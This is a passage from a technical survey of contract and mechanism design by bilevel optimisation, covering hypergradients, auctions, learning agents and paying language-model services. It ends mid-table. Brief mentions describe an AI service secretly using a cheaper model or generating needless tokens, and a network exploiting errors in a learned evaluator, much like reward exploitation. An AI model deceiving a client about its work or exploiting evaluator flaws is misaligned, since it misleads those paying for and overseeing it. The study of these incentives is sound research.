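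The agent's marginal payoff from effort is b − ca, so the agent chooses a = b/c. The principal sets the fixed payment, which may be negative, so that the agent only just accepts. The principal therefore keeps the whole joint gain, apart from a constant for the agent's outside option:

> F(b, a) = a − c·a²/2 − r·b²σ²/2.

The direct effect of a higher share is −r·b·σ², the cost of exposing the agent to more risk. One more unit of effort is worth 1 − ca = 1 − b to the principal, and the agent's effort rises by 1/c per unit of b. The hypergradient is therefore

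> dF/db = −r·b·σ² + (1 − b)/c,

which is zero at b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

With r = c = 1 and σ² = 1/4, the best share b is 0.8. At b = 0.5, the hypergradient is 0.375. If the principal starts there and moves b by 0.4 times the hypergradient each time, the share rises to 0.65, 0.725 and then 0.7625, halving the remaining distance at each step. Noisier output makes a high share more expensive, and at σ² = 4 the best share is 0.2. A risk-neutral agent (r = 0) should get the whole output, which amounts to the agent buying the business for a fixed fee.

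### An algorithm for many actions

When the agent chooses n things at once, f_yy is an n × n matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Dividing by f_yy then means solving n linear equations. For an agent with 10,000 separate tasks, the matrix has 100 million entries. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, avoid building it. Each round of their algorithm has three stages:

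1. Inner ascent: starting from the action reached in the previous round, take up to 50 small steps uphill on the agent's payoff, stopping early if the slope is almost zero.
2. Conjugate gradients: find the vector v that solves f_yy · v = F_y. This standard method needs only products of the Hessian with trial vectors, at most 20 of them here, and software can compute each product without storing the matrix.
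3. Outer step: compute the hypergradient F_x − f_xy · v and move the contract by 0.001 times the result, within any limits on the payments.

When payoffs depend on chance, the algorithm averages them over 1,024 simulated outcomes. It reuses the same random draws throughout a round, so differences between contracts don't come from luck.

Starting each inner ascent from the previous action matters a great deal, because 50 steps may not bring the agent close to the best response. In the Holmstrom–Milgrom model with c = 1, 50 steps of the size used close only about 22 per cent of the gap between the current effort and the best response. The contract changes slowly, so the agent's action approaches the best response over many rounds. The linear tests ran for a million rounds.

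Galanti and colleagues tested the algorithm on six linear models with known formulas. These included the Holmstrom–Milgrom model and models of pay for several separate tasks, pay that depends on a peer's results, and insurance for customers who can take precautions. The algorithm recovered the payoffs and contracts to high precision, even as costs and risk aversion varied from 0.001 to 100.

The other tests used nonlinear models, such as pay that follows an S-shaped curve in output. No formula was available for these, so Galanti and colleagues compared their results with a search over a grid of 10,000 contracts and 200 actions. The payoffs were usually close to those from the grid, but the contracts often differed. They explain that several contracts can give the same payoffs. That is plausible, but it can't explain the cases in which the payoffs also differed moderately, which they attribute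 to sampling noise and sensitivity to the grid solution. These models had one action and two contract parameters, so they don't test the method on the large problems for which its matrix-free design is most useful.

### Unrolling the agent's learning

The designer can also find y′(x) by simulating how the agent arrives at its response. Suppose the worker repeatedly adjusts effort by a tenth of the marginal payoff:

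> yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.1(x − yₜ).

After T steps, effort is an explicit function of x, and the designer can differentiate this function one step at a time. This method, called unrolling, avoids the linear equations, but stopping too early biases the result. If the worker starts at an effort of 0.5, unrolling 10 steps gives a best share of 0.37, while unrolling 50 steps gives 0.499, close to the exact answer of 0.5.

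Unrolling also uses a lot of memory, because applying the chain rule backwards requires the state at every intermediate step. Corecco and colleagues, who design incentives for large populations, unroll 400 learning steps. They save only some of the states and recompute the others when needed, so memory grows with the square root of the number of steps. For an auction with 25 rounds of bidding, this cut memory use from 16,960 to 826 MiB with no loss of speed. With 50 rounds, ordinary unrolling did not run on a single H100 graphics processor, while their method needed 1,076 MiB.

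Treating the bidders as a continuous distribution, in which no single bidder affects the whole, makes large populations manageable. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1/√N for N bidders, so quadrupling the number of bidders halves it. In simulations with about 100 bidders, the predicted revenue was already very close to the actual revenue.

In Corecco and colleagues' main tests, a neural network with about 200,000 weights set the payments and the number of goods to sell in each of four or five rounds. It earned more than a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, in all three settings. It also beat versions of the same network trained by trying random changes. The researchers also used the method for congestion pricing. In a model of people choosing where to sit on a beach with one popular bar, the learned prices spread the crowd more evenly.

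### Solving the agent's problem twice

Penalty methods need only first derivatives. They solve the agent's problem once as it stands and once with a slight bias towards the designer's interests. Let y* maximise f, and let y_δ maximise f + δF for some small δ. The bias moves the response by about −δF_y/f_yy. The resulting change in f_x, divided by δ, gives the missing part of the hypergradient:

> (f_x(x, y_δ) − f_x(x, y*))/δ ≈ −F_y · f_yx/f_yy.

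At a share of 1/4 and with δ = 0.01, the biased worker chooses effort 0.2575 instead of 0.25. Since f_x is y, the estimate is 0.0075/0.01 = 0.75, which matches the indirect effect found earlier. This method is another form of the value-function penalty, because maximising f + δF over y gives the same y as maximising F + ξ(f − V) with ξ = 1/δ.

This shortcut can fail when there are several agents. Suppose worker B's best effort equals B's share, worker A's best effort equals A's share plus half of B's effort, and the employer cares only about A's effort. Raising B's share by 1 raises A's effort by 1/2. But adding a small multiple of A's effort to both workers' payoffs makes only A work harder, because B can't affect that term directly, so the estimated benefit of raising B's share is zero.

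*First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to a matrix that needs transposing. For a single agent the Hessian is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing. For several agents, the corresponding matrix records how each agent's choice affects the others' marginal payoffs, and these effects need not be equal in both directions. The paper corrects the error by changing the second problem, using small differences in the agents' payoffs to build an auxiliary game in which the direction of influence is reversed. In the example, B's effort in the auxiliary game rises by half as much as A's, which gives the correct estimate of 1/2.

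They apply the method to first-price auctions, which are widespread in online advertising. The winner pays their own bid, so bidders have reason to bid less than their values. The revelation principle often lets a designer consider only truthful auctions, but not when the format is fixed in advance. The designer then has to predict how bids change with the rules. For two bidders with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a minimum price of 1/2 raises the equilibrium bid of a bidder with a value of 0.8 from 0.40 to about 0.56.

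In the experiments, neural networks represented both the auction and the bidding strategies.

| Auction with two bidders | Revenue of the learned auction | Revenue of the truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, values between 0 and 1 | 0.404 | 0.417 |
| One item, one bidder's values up to 4/3 and the other's up to 4/5 | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| Two items, values between 0 and 1 | 0.842 | 0.878 |

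The one-item benchmarks are Myerson's optimal auctions, and the two-item benchmark is GemNet, a learned truthful auction. The new method reached higher revenue faster than both the exact hypergradient and a method that tries random changes. However, a first-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 also earns 0.417 in the first setting, so the learned auction earned about 3 per cent less than a simple rule of the same kind. The convergence proof requires the bidders' game to be well behaved near the equilibrium. Auctions can have several equilibria or none, so the algorithm starts from a first-price auction and follows one local equilibrium as the rules change.

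### Incentives for reinforcement learners

The agent may be a reinforcement learner, which learns a policy for acting in an environment over time. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a designer who offers side payments to several independent learners. They use the value-function constraint and adopt the optimistic convention for ties. The derivatives are simple. If the designer pays a robot for visiting a location, the derivative of the robot's expected reward with respect to that payment is the discounted frequency of its visits there. The algorithm only has to compare these frequencies under the current policy and the best one to see how the payment affects the gap between them.

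The main test has two robots on a six-by-six grid. Each robot earns 10 for reaching its main goal and 8 for reaching either of two lesser goals, but the designer wants both robots to go to lesser goals. All three runs begin with payments of 2 and differ only in the robots' initial policies.

| Initial policies | Final payments | Designer's payoff, net of the cost of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's best response to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
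| The policies that are best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach a lesser goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The robots were very nearly at a best response at the end of every run, so all three results meet the constraint. The most natural starting point, with robots that already respond optimally, gave by far the worst result. The proof guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change helps. A payment too small to change a robot's route adds cost without any benefit, so a local search will tend to cut it.

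### Equilibrium solvers as components

For games among several agents, a neural network can replace the inner solver. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, first train a network to predict the equilibrium of any two-player game with two to 16 actions per player. They use correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player gains by choosing another. A game can have many such equilibria, so the network predicts the most random one, allowing small gains from deviating. This equilibrium is unique and almost always changes smoothly with the payoffs.

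A second network takes a contract problem as input and outputs payments for both agents. It is trained with gradients computed through the equilibrium network, which stays fixed. Once trained, it can produce payments for a new problem immediately, whereas the other methods have to start again.

When evaluated with the equilibrium network, the proposed contracts raised the principal's payoff by an average of 0.25 over offering no contract, and 79 per cent of them did no harm. When evaluated with an exact solver, the average gain was only 0.05, and 52 per cent did no harm. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the contract network was exploiting errors in the equilibrium network, much as a model can exploit errors in a reward. They propose continuing to train the equilibrium network on the games that the contract network produces. Improving each contract by a short local search with the exact solver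 raised the average gain to 0.29.

### When the agent jumps

The hypergradient derivation assumed that the agent's response changes smoothly, but an agent with a short list of actions either keeps its current action or switches to another. In the earlier three-action example, suppose the principal pays t for the best outcome and nothing for the others.

| Payment t | Agent's action | Principal's profit | Slope of the profit |
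|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 to just below 3 | 2 | 4 − t/2 | −1/2 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 6 − 5t/6 | −5/6 |

Within each row, the agent's action does not respond to t, so the hypergradient contains only the direct cost of paying more. At t = 2.99 the profit is about 2.5 and the slope is −1/2, although raising the payment by 0.01 would increase the profit to 3.5. Gradient ascent instead cuts the payment towards 2, and a step slightly past 2 leaves the principal with no profit and a slope of zero.

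*Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023) proves that when the agent has finitely many actions, the best contract always lies on the edge of one of these linear pieces. The hypergradient is therefore undefined at that contract. The paper's method trains a network that can represent jumps, then searches the learned function for the best contract.

An agent's best action can jump even when actions are continuous. In Mirrlees's example, an inner ascent that always starts from the previous action would stay on the agent's lower peak and lead the designer to the same false solution Renner's solver found.

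Averaging over many types of agent can make the designer's payoff smooth, but the designer still can't find its slope by averaging the slopes for each type. Suppose a seller posts a price o to a buyer whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average revenue is o(1 − o), with slope 1 − 2o. For any particular buyer, the slope is 1 if the buyer purchases and 0 otherwise, so the average of the individual slopes is 1 − o. This is positive at every price below 1, so a seller who followed it would keep raising the price until nobody bought. It omits the −o term, which comes from buyers who value the good at barely more than the price and stop buying when the price rises.

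*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies mechanisms that make a series of decisions. These mechanisms choose the plan that maximises a weighted sum of the agents' reported rewards plus a bonus for certain decisions, and they set payments that make honest reporting optimal. The best plan can change abruptly as the designer adjusts the weights and bonuses. Curry, Thoma and colleagues tried two remedies. One estimates the slope of average revenue from random trial changes to the weights and bonuses. The other adds a small reward for randomness to the inner problem so that the plan changes smoothly.

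In one test, the mechanism sold three identical items in sequence to four bidders. The standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each winner for the loss they cause the other bidders, earned 0.60. The version with a reward for randomness earned 0.91, mainly by sometimes withholding an item, and the version with random trial changes earned 0.89. With five bidders and two items, competition already kept prices high, and the best improvement was less than 1 per cent. Each gradient method took at most about an hour. A search over 10,000 random settings took up to 31 hours and usually found worse mechanisms.

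An example from Wei and colleagues shows that smoothing helps only near a jump. The designer gains 5 if either of two followers changes course and 6 if both do. One follower needs a payment of 1 to change course and the other needs 2. The best plan is to pay 1 to the cheaper follower, for a net gain of 4, but paying nothing is also a stationary point. If the followers choose with the level of randomness used in the example and the designer pays only the cheaper one, the best payment is about 1.23, and the slope points towards it from payments above about 0.77. From payments below 0.77, gradient ascent still ends near zero.

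A designer who has only one number to set can try a range of values instead of using gradients. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes with a trained agent, on mathematics problems and with pairs of language models such as the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. The share it chose was close to the theoretical optimum. Jumps cause no difficulty for this kind of search, but the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of payments. A contract with ten payments and 21 possible levels for each has about 17 trillion combinations.

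## Agents that respond imperfectly or learn

The methods so far mostly assume that the agent finds its best response exactly. A real agent may misjudge the odds, stop searching early or ignore small differences in pay. Under the contract (0, 0, 3) in the three-action example, the slightest error can lead the agent to choose action 2.

### An agent within δ of its best

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, let the agent take any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best available. They assume the agent takes whichever of these actions is worst for the principal, which extends the pessimistic convention for ties. In the three-action example, the principal must then make action 2 at least δ worse for the agent than action 3. For small δ, this raises the payment for the best outcome from 3 to 3 + 3δ and lowers the principal's profit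 to 3.5 − 2.5δ. With δ = 0.1, the payment is 3.3 and the profit is 3.25. A best contract exists here, unlike in the pessimistic problem with exact ties, because an action exactly δ worse than the agent's best is not a possible response.

For a general bound, scale money so that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and let OPT be the principal's best profit when the agent responds exactly. The principal can then always keep at least

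> OPT − 2√δ + δ.

In the proof, the principal gives the agent a small fraction ε of its net profit, as in the earlier remedy for ties. Suppose the agent picks an action whose net profit, before sharing, is d lower than that of the intended action. Without the share, the intended action was at least as good for the agent, so with the share it is better by at least εd. The agent gives up less than δ, so d is less than δ/ε. The principal therefore loses at most δ/ε through the agent's error and at most ε through sharing. The sum is smallest at ε = √δ, where it equals 2√δ. The agent bears a fraction ε of the loss from its error, which lowers the bound by δ to 2√δ − δ.

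When δ is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.19, far more than the loss in the three-action example, which is only proportional to δ. But no better general bound of this form exists, because Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct problems with many actions in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

An imprecise agent also limits how much the principal can earn. The agent can always do nothing at no cost, so a principal who wants any profit must offer the agent at least δ, and can earn at most the largest possible joint gain minus δ. For example, suppose the agent can produce success or failure at no cost, and success is worth 1. An exact best responder that breaks ties in the principal's favour needs no pay, but an imprecise agent needs δ.

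### Why these contracts are easy to compute

To find the best contract for such an agent, the principal guesses which action i is the agent's best response and which action k, among those the agent might take instead, is worst for the principal. Every other action j must then be either at least δ worse than i for the agent or at least as good as k for the principal. Because each action can meet this condition in two ways, n actions could require 2ⁿ separate programs for each guess.

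In a contract problem, however, both conditions set an upper limit on the same quantity, the expected payment for action j:

> expected payment for j ≤ cⱼ + U(i) − δ, or
> expected payment for j ≤ Rⱼ − Π(k),

where Rⱼ is the expected value of action j to the principal and Π(k) is the principal's profit from action k. Only the higher limit matters. The second is higher when the joint gain from j, Rⱼ − cⱼ, exceeds U(i) + Π(k) − δ. A payment only moves money from one side to the other, so joint gains do not depend on the contract. The principal can therefore rank the actions by joint gain, and one cut-off in the ranking determines which limit applies to each action. There are n + 1 possible cut-offs for each of the n² guesses, and each requires one linear program. With 50 actions this makes 127,500 programs in all, instead of 2⁵⁰ for each guess.

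In a general leader–follower game, the leader's choice can change the joint payoff as well as how it is divided, so this ranking is not available. Jiarui Gan and co-authors proved in 2023 that even approximating the leader's best robust choice is NP-hard. The leader's loss in such games also depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer each action, whereas a principal can always bring the agent's interests closer to its own by sharing profit.

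Some errors are systematic. Suppose effort costs the agent 0.3 and leads to success half the time, but the agent believes effort leads to success three quarters of the time. Success is impossible without effort. A bonus of 0.4 for success is enough to persuade this agent to make the effort, although its true expected value is only 0.2. An agent with correct beliefs would need a bonus of 0.6. In general, the incentive constraints depend on the agent's beliefs, while the principal's objective depends on the true probabilities.

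In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for tasks with several steps. In 20 small random examples, the principal promised more to agents with wrong beliefs but paid them less on average, and so earned more. If the principal doesn't know the agent's beliefs, it can start with a list of possible beliefs and update the probability of each after seeing the agent's actions.

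### When the designer knows only some of the actions

The agent may also have options that the principal has never considered. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows some of the agent's actions and judges each contract by its worst result across all the other actions the agent might have. Carroll proved that the best linear contract does at least as well on this measure as any non-random contract.

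A linear contract provides a guarantee because it ties the agent's pay to the principal's profit. Suppose one known action has expected output R and costs c. With a share α, the agent can get αR − c from this action, so it will take an unknown action only if that pays at least as much. The unknown action's expected output must therefore be at least R − c/α, and the principal keeps at least

> (1 − α)(R − c/α).

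The guarantee is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, state Carroll's result in this form, where the principal chooses the known action with the largest guarantee. In the three-action example, action 3 has R = 6 and c = 2, so the best share is 0.58 and the guarantee is 1.07.

The contract (0, 0, 3) guarantees much less. Under this contract, the agent can get 0.5 from the known actions, but would get just as much from an unknown, costless action that produces the best outcome one time in six. If the agent chose that action, the principal would earn only (7 − 3)/6, or about 0.67.

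The same contract illustrates the idea of Carroll's proof. Plotted against output, its payments are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). The most damaging unknown action mixes outputs 0 and 7. The straight line through the points for those two outputs is a linear contract that pays the agent 3/7 of output. It pays the same as the original contract for outputs 0 and 7, and more for output 1. The higher payment improves the agent's known options, so an unknown action must produce more before the agent will take it. The guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95, and adjusting the share raises it to 1.07.

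For any other contract, a line through the most damaging mixture also lies on or above all the payments. If it lay below one of them, a worse mixture would exist. The line may include a fixed payment, which the principal can drop without changing the agent's choice. Dütting and colleagues explain that such proofs generally work by finding, for every non-linear contract, one case in which it earns no more than some linear contract guarantees in all cases. They report a similar result for a principal who knows each action's cost and expected output but not the full distribution.

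Protecting against unknown actions lowers the principal's payoff if the agent has only the three known ones. A share of 0.58 then earns the principal 2.54, compared with 3.5 under (0, 0, 3).

The principal can get a better guarantee by drawing the share at random, because an unknown action that does the most damage at one share may be unattractive to the agent at another. This works only if the set of unknown actions doesn't depend on the draw. Peng and Tang derive the best distribution of shares and show that its advantage over any fixed contract can be arbitrarily large. In the three-action example, their formula gives a guarantee of 1.83, with shares between 0 and about 0.70.

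### Three kinds of learning agent

Many agents, including models trained by reward, learn which actions pay through experience. Suppose that the same contract problem repeats for T rounds and the agent chooses each action using what it has learned from earlier payoffs. Researchers describe such agents by how well they do in hindsight:

- An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by taking one fixed action in every round. A no-regret agent's average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.
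- Swap regret compares the agent's record with consistent replacements, such as taking action 1 every time it took action 2. A no-swap-regret agent meets this stricter standard.
- A mean-based agent almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best action. Several common algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have paid well.

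If the principal offers the same contract in every round, a no-regret agent eventually behaves almost like a best-responding one. The three kinds of agent behave differently when the contract changes.

### Paying for half the rounds

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) show how a principal can exploit a mean-based agent. In their example, success is worth 1 and the agent has three actions.

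| Action | Chance of success | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that best-responds takes action 2 when its share of the output reaches 1/3 and action 3 when it reaches 2/3. The principal earns 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 in the first case and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 in the second, so the best fixed contract earns 1/3 per round.

Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 and nothing for the rest. The agent takes action 3 in the first half, and both action 2 and action 3 build up a total payoff of about 100. After pay stops, each round lowers the total for action 3 by 1/2 and the total for action 2 by 1/6. The agent switches to action 2 and keeps taking it without pay, because that action's total is still above zero.

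| After round | Total payoff of action 1 | Total payoff of action 2 | Total payoff of action 3 | Principal's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 |

The principal earns 500, or 5/12 per round, compared with 400 from the best fixed contract. The agent gains 100 in the first half and loses it in the second, ending with zero. No single action would have given it more over all the rounds, so it has no regret. But it has swap regret, because it would have gained 100 by taking action 1 whenever it took action 2.

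A mean-based agent in effect best-responds to the average of all past contracts. In the example, the average share is 2/3 at round 600 and falls to 1/3 by the end. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that some such contract is optimal if the principal uses only linear contracts. If the principal were still paying something during the fall, it could move that money earlier, which would keep the agent on the more productive action for longer and leave the final average share unchanged. To find the best free-fall contract, the principal need only compare pairs of switching shares at which the average could start and finish.

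With general contracts, free fall is not always best. In one problem with four actions and four outcomes, the principal earns at most 0.753 per round with free fall, but at least 0.764 with another contract that changes over time.

The agent can also gain from being exploited. Sometimes the most productive actions are too expensive to induce with a fixed contract, but become worthwhile if the principal can recover part of the cost during the fall. Guruganesh and colleagues give a family of problems in which both sides gain this way, and the ratio of their new payoffs to their old ones grows with the number of actions. In these problems, a no-swap-regret agent would earn less than a mean-based one.

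### Why the advantage depends on knowing the end

The principal in the example has to know when the last round will be. If the relationship ends at round 600, the principal has paid for all the effort and earned only 1/3 per round. If it continues past round 1,200 without pay, the agent switches to action 1 and produces nothing, so by round 1,500 the principal's average profit has fallen back to 1/3 per round.

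The extra profit comes from lowering the average share, which can't fall below zero, and the principal can raise the average again only by paying more. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no contract can earn a given percentage more than the best fixed contract at every date in the range. If changing the contract would have helped with a known end date, some advantage remains when the range is narrower, but it shrinks as the range widens.

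### What a designer can gain or lose

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, connect learning to approximate best response. They show that a designer who uses a fixed contract against a no-regret agent faces, on average, an agent that randomises and falls short of its best payoff by the average regret, ρ. The designer can therefore secure nearly OPT. For contracts with payments of at most P and rewards of at most R, the guarantee for small ρ is

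> OPT − 2√(2(R + P)Pρ/G).

Here G measures how strongly contracts can separate the agent's actions: for every action, some contract makes it at least G better for the agent than any other. Against a no-swap-regret agent, the designer cannot earn more than

> OPT + Pρ/G,

where ρ is now the average swap regret. This limit holds even if the designer knows the agent's algorithm and changes the contract every round.

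The loss involves a square root because an agent with a small average error can occasionally make large errors. In the three-action example, suppose the principal pays 3 + 3s for the best outcome, which makes action 2 worse for the agent than action 3 by s. An agent with average regret ρ can then take action 2 in a fraction ρ/s of the rounds, and the principal loses about 1 each time. The extra pay costs 2.5s, so the total loss is about 2.5s + ρ/s. When ρ is 0.001, the best choice is s = 0.02, and the loss is about 0.1. If the agent were within 0.001 of its best in every round, the principal would lose only 0.0025.

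The principal's possible gain is at most proportional to ρ, rather than to its square root. If an agent accepts a loss of ρ in the principal's favour, the principal can cut the payment for the best outcome from 3 to 3 − 3ρ and still get action 3, which saves 2.5ρ. In general, a small change in the contract would make such an agent's behaviour an exact best response, at a cost proportional to ρ. The principal cannot earn more than OPT from an exact best responder, so the gain over OPT before the change cannot exceed that cost.

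The average regret of standard algorithms falls in proportion to 1/√T, so after 10,000 rounds the possible loss is of order 0.1 and the possible gain is of order 0.01. These figures omit constants, which can be large when G is small.

These results hold even if the designer doesn't commit. In Lin and Chen's model, the agent chooses its strategy first in each round and the designer can then respond. A no-swap-regret agent still prevents the designer from earning much more than OPT in the long run, because exploiting the agent in one round affects what it learns for later rounds. The limit does not apply to mean-based agents, as the free-fall contract shows, or to agents with hidden types, which the designer can sometimes exploit even if they have no swap regret.

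### When the designer must learn too

A principal may not know the agent's costs or the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose it posts a contract in each of T rounds, a new agent best-responds, and the principal sees only the outcome. The principal's regret is its total shortfall compared with the best fixed contract.

Dütting and colleagues report 2023 results by Banghua Zhu and co-authors showing that, for linear contracts, the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). Setting the share slightly too low can make the agent switch to a much worse action, but setting it too high by ε reduces the principal's payoff by only about ε per round. The principal can therefore try a grid of shares spaced ε apart. This adds about εT to the regret because the best share may lie between two grid points, and finding the best of the 1/ε shares on the grid adds about √(T/ε). Both terms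 equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3).

General contracts have no such safe direction, because raising one payment may draw the agent towards a worse action. Zhu and co-authors gave an algorithm whose regret with m outcomes grows roughly as T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), which is nearly proportional to T when m is large.

In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) found the exact rate, T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. This is below the lower bound that the 2023 paper stated for many outcomes. They trace the conflict to an error in the earlier proof, which used more than m outcome dimensions and treated the agent's losses in each dimension separately instead of adding them.

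Ai and colleagues' algorithm relies on two facts. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which actions are best for the agent, so only m − 1 payment differences matter. When the principal changes a contract, the outcome probabilities shift, on balance, towards the outcomes whose payments have risen relative to the others. These facts let them combine payments and outcome probabilities into new coordinates. When these coordinates change gradually, so do the payments and the probabilities, even where a small change in payments alone would make the probabilities jump. A grid in these coordinates has about (1/ε)^(m−1) points, and balancing the two losses as before gives the new rate.

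After a million rounds, the rate implies the following average losses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Number of outcomes | Average loss per round, as a share of the largest reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 3 per cent |
| 5 | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 28 per cent |

A finer performance scale can make the best contract more profitable but also harder to find. This difficulty is a worst case, and the principal can learn faster if the agent has few actions or output responds regularly to effort. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that if agents also best-respond only to within δ, the principal's loss relative to the best contract for exact best responders rises by at most about 2√δ per round.

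### Paying for delegated language-model work

In August 2026, *Contracting for LLM Delegation* applied these ideas to a firm that gives tasks to an AI service and sees only the quality of the answers. The service chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (pieces of text) the model may generate. If the firm pays by the token, the service has reason to generate more text than the task needs. It may also secretly use a cheaper model. The study instead considers paying the service a share α of the answer's value.

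The accuracy of each model rises with the number of tokens, x, but levels off at a ceiling M:

> accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how quickly it approaches the ceiling. If each token costs c, the service uses no tokens until its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that, it chooses x = ln(α/τ)/k, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). If only one model were available, the firm's best share would be √τ.

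When the service can choose between two models, the firm may have to pay more to get the better one. Suppose the cheap model has a ceiling of 50 per cent and τ = 0.04, and the strong model has a ceiling of 80 per cent and τ = 0.09. A firm that could insist on the strong model would offer a share of 0.30. But at that share the service earns more by using the cheap model, and it switches to the strong one only when the share reaches about 0.36.

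| Share paid to the service | Model used | Accuracy | Firm's profit, in percentage points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 40 | 32.0 |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 43 | 30.3 |
| 0.36 | Strong | 60 | 38.4 |
| 0.40 | Strong | 62 | 37.2 |

The firm should offer 0.36. Offering slightly more costs it little, but offering slightly less loses the strong model. Linear contracts are easier to learn because it is safe to err on the high side.

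Some reasoning models need many tokens before they produce any correct answers. The service then pays a fixed cost before it earns anything, so it needs a larger share to use such a model at all. If both models need the same number of these initial tokens and approach their ceilings at the same rate, the share at which the service switches to the strong model also rises.

To test the theory, the researchers measured accuracy curves for six pairs of open-weight models from three families, using mathematics problems and questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. They then used bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and tracking the results, to play both the firm and the service. The firm's search over possible shares, described earlier, ended near the optimum, and the service's choices of model and token budget were close to the predicted ones.

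This is evidence that simple learners can find the best linear contract when costs and accuracy curves resemble those of real models. A bandit algorithm made the service's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would respond to an offer of pay. The results above don't imply that two learners would succeed here, because only one side learns in each of them. Guruganesh and colleagues list learning by both sides as an open problem.

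## A trained model as the agent: where the comparison holds and where it fails

A worker or an AI service has its own costs and aims before anyone offers it a contract, whereas a model in training gets much of its objective from the reward. The bilevel program still fits because the trainer picks a reward, training produces a policy that scores well on it, and the trainer judges that policy by some other standard.

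The upper-level standard varies between applications. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes two applications, reward shaping and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward shaping is used when a task's own reward is too rare or partly wrong. A robot rewarded only for leaving a maze may wander for a long time without learning anything. The trainer therefore adds smaller rewards for progress to the lower-level objective, and judges the result at the upper level by how often the robot gets out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the lower level trains a policy on a learned reward, and the upper level adjusts that reward so that its predicted preferences match those people state. People compare answers that the policy itself produced, so changing the reward also changes the evidence for judging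 it. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) treats both applications as cases of one formulation, alongside contract design, mechanism design and tax design.

Wang and colleagues use a third standard, the user's expected utility, and their version has an exact solution at the lower level.

### The policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let ρ₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. The agent chooses new probabilities ρ(y) to solve

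> maximise Σ ρ(y) r(y) − β Σ ρ(y) ln(ρ(y)/ρ₀(y)) over ρ.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution reweights the base model by the exponential of the reward:

> ρᵣ(y) = ρ₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of ρ from ρᵣ. Only the divergence depends on ρ. It is zero at ρ = ρᵣ and positive everywhere else, so ρᵣ is the only best response and β ln Z is the agent's value function.

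Few lower-level problems are this convenient. The agent is never indifferent between two policies, so the designer needs no convention for ties, and the policy changes smoothly with the reward, so the hypergradient always exists. The reward costs the trainer nothing, which removes the direct effect and leaves only the effect through the policy. If u(y) is the user's utility from response y and F is its current average, then

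> dF/dr(y) = ρᵣ(y)(u(y) − F)/β.

Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier PARL framework needs the policy's Hessian, which is impractical to obtain for a large language model. The closed form does not require the Hessian.

### Why the best capped reward is a threshold

Raising the reward for a response helps the user exactly when that response is better than the current average, according to the hypergradient. With no limit on rewards, the trainer would keep raising some and lowering others, moving the policy further and further from the base model. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a cap B. The best reward is then B for every response whose utility is above the resulting policy's average, and 0 for every response below it. A reward equal to the user's true utility is generally not optimal, because it gives intermediate rewards to middling responses.

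Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, and the base model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Let β be 1 and the cap be 2.

| Rewards for the three responses | Resulting probabilities | User's average utility | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
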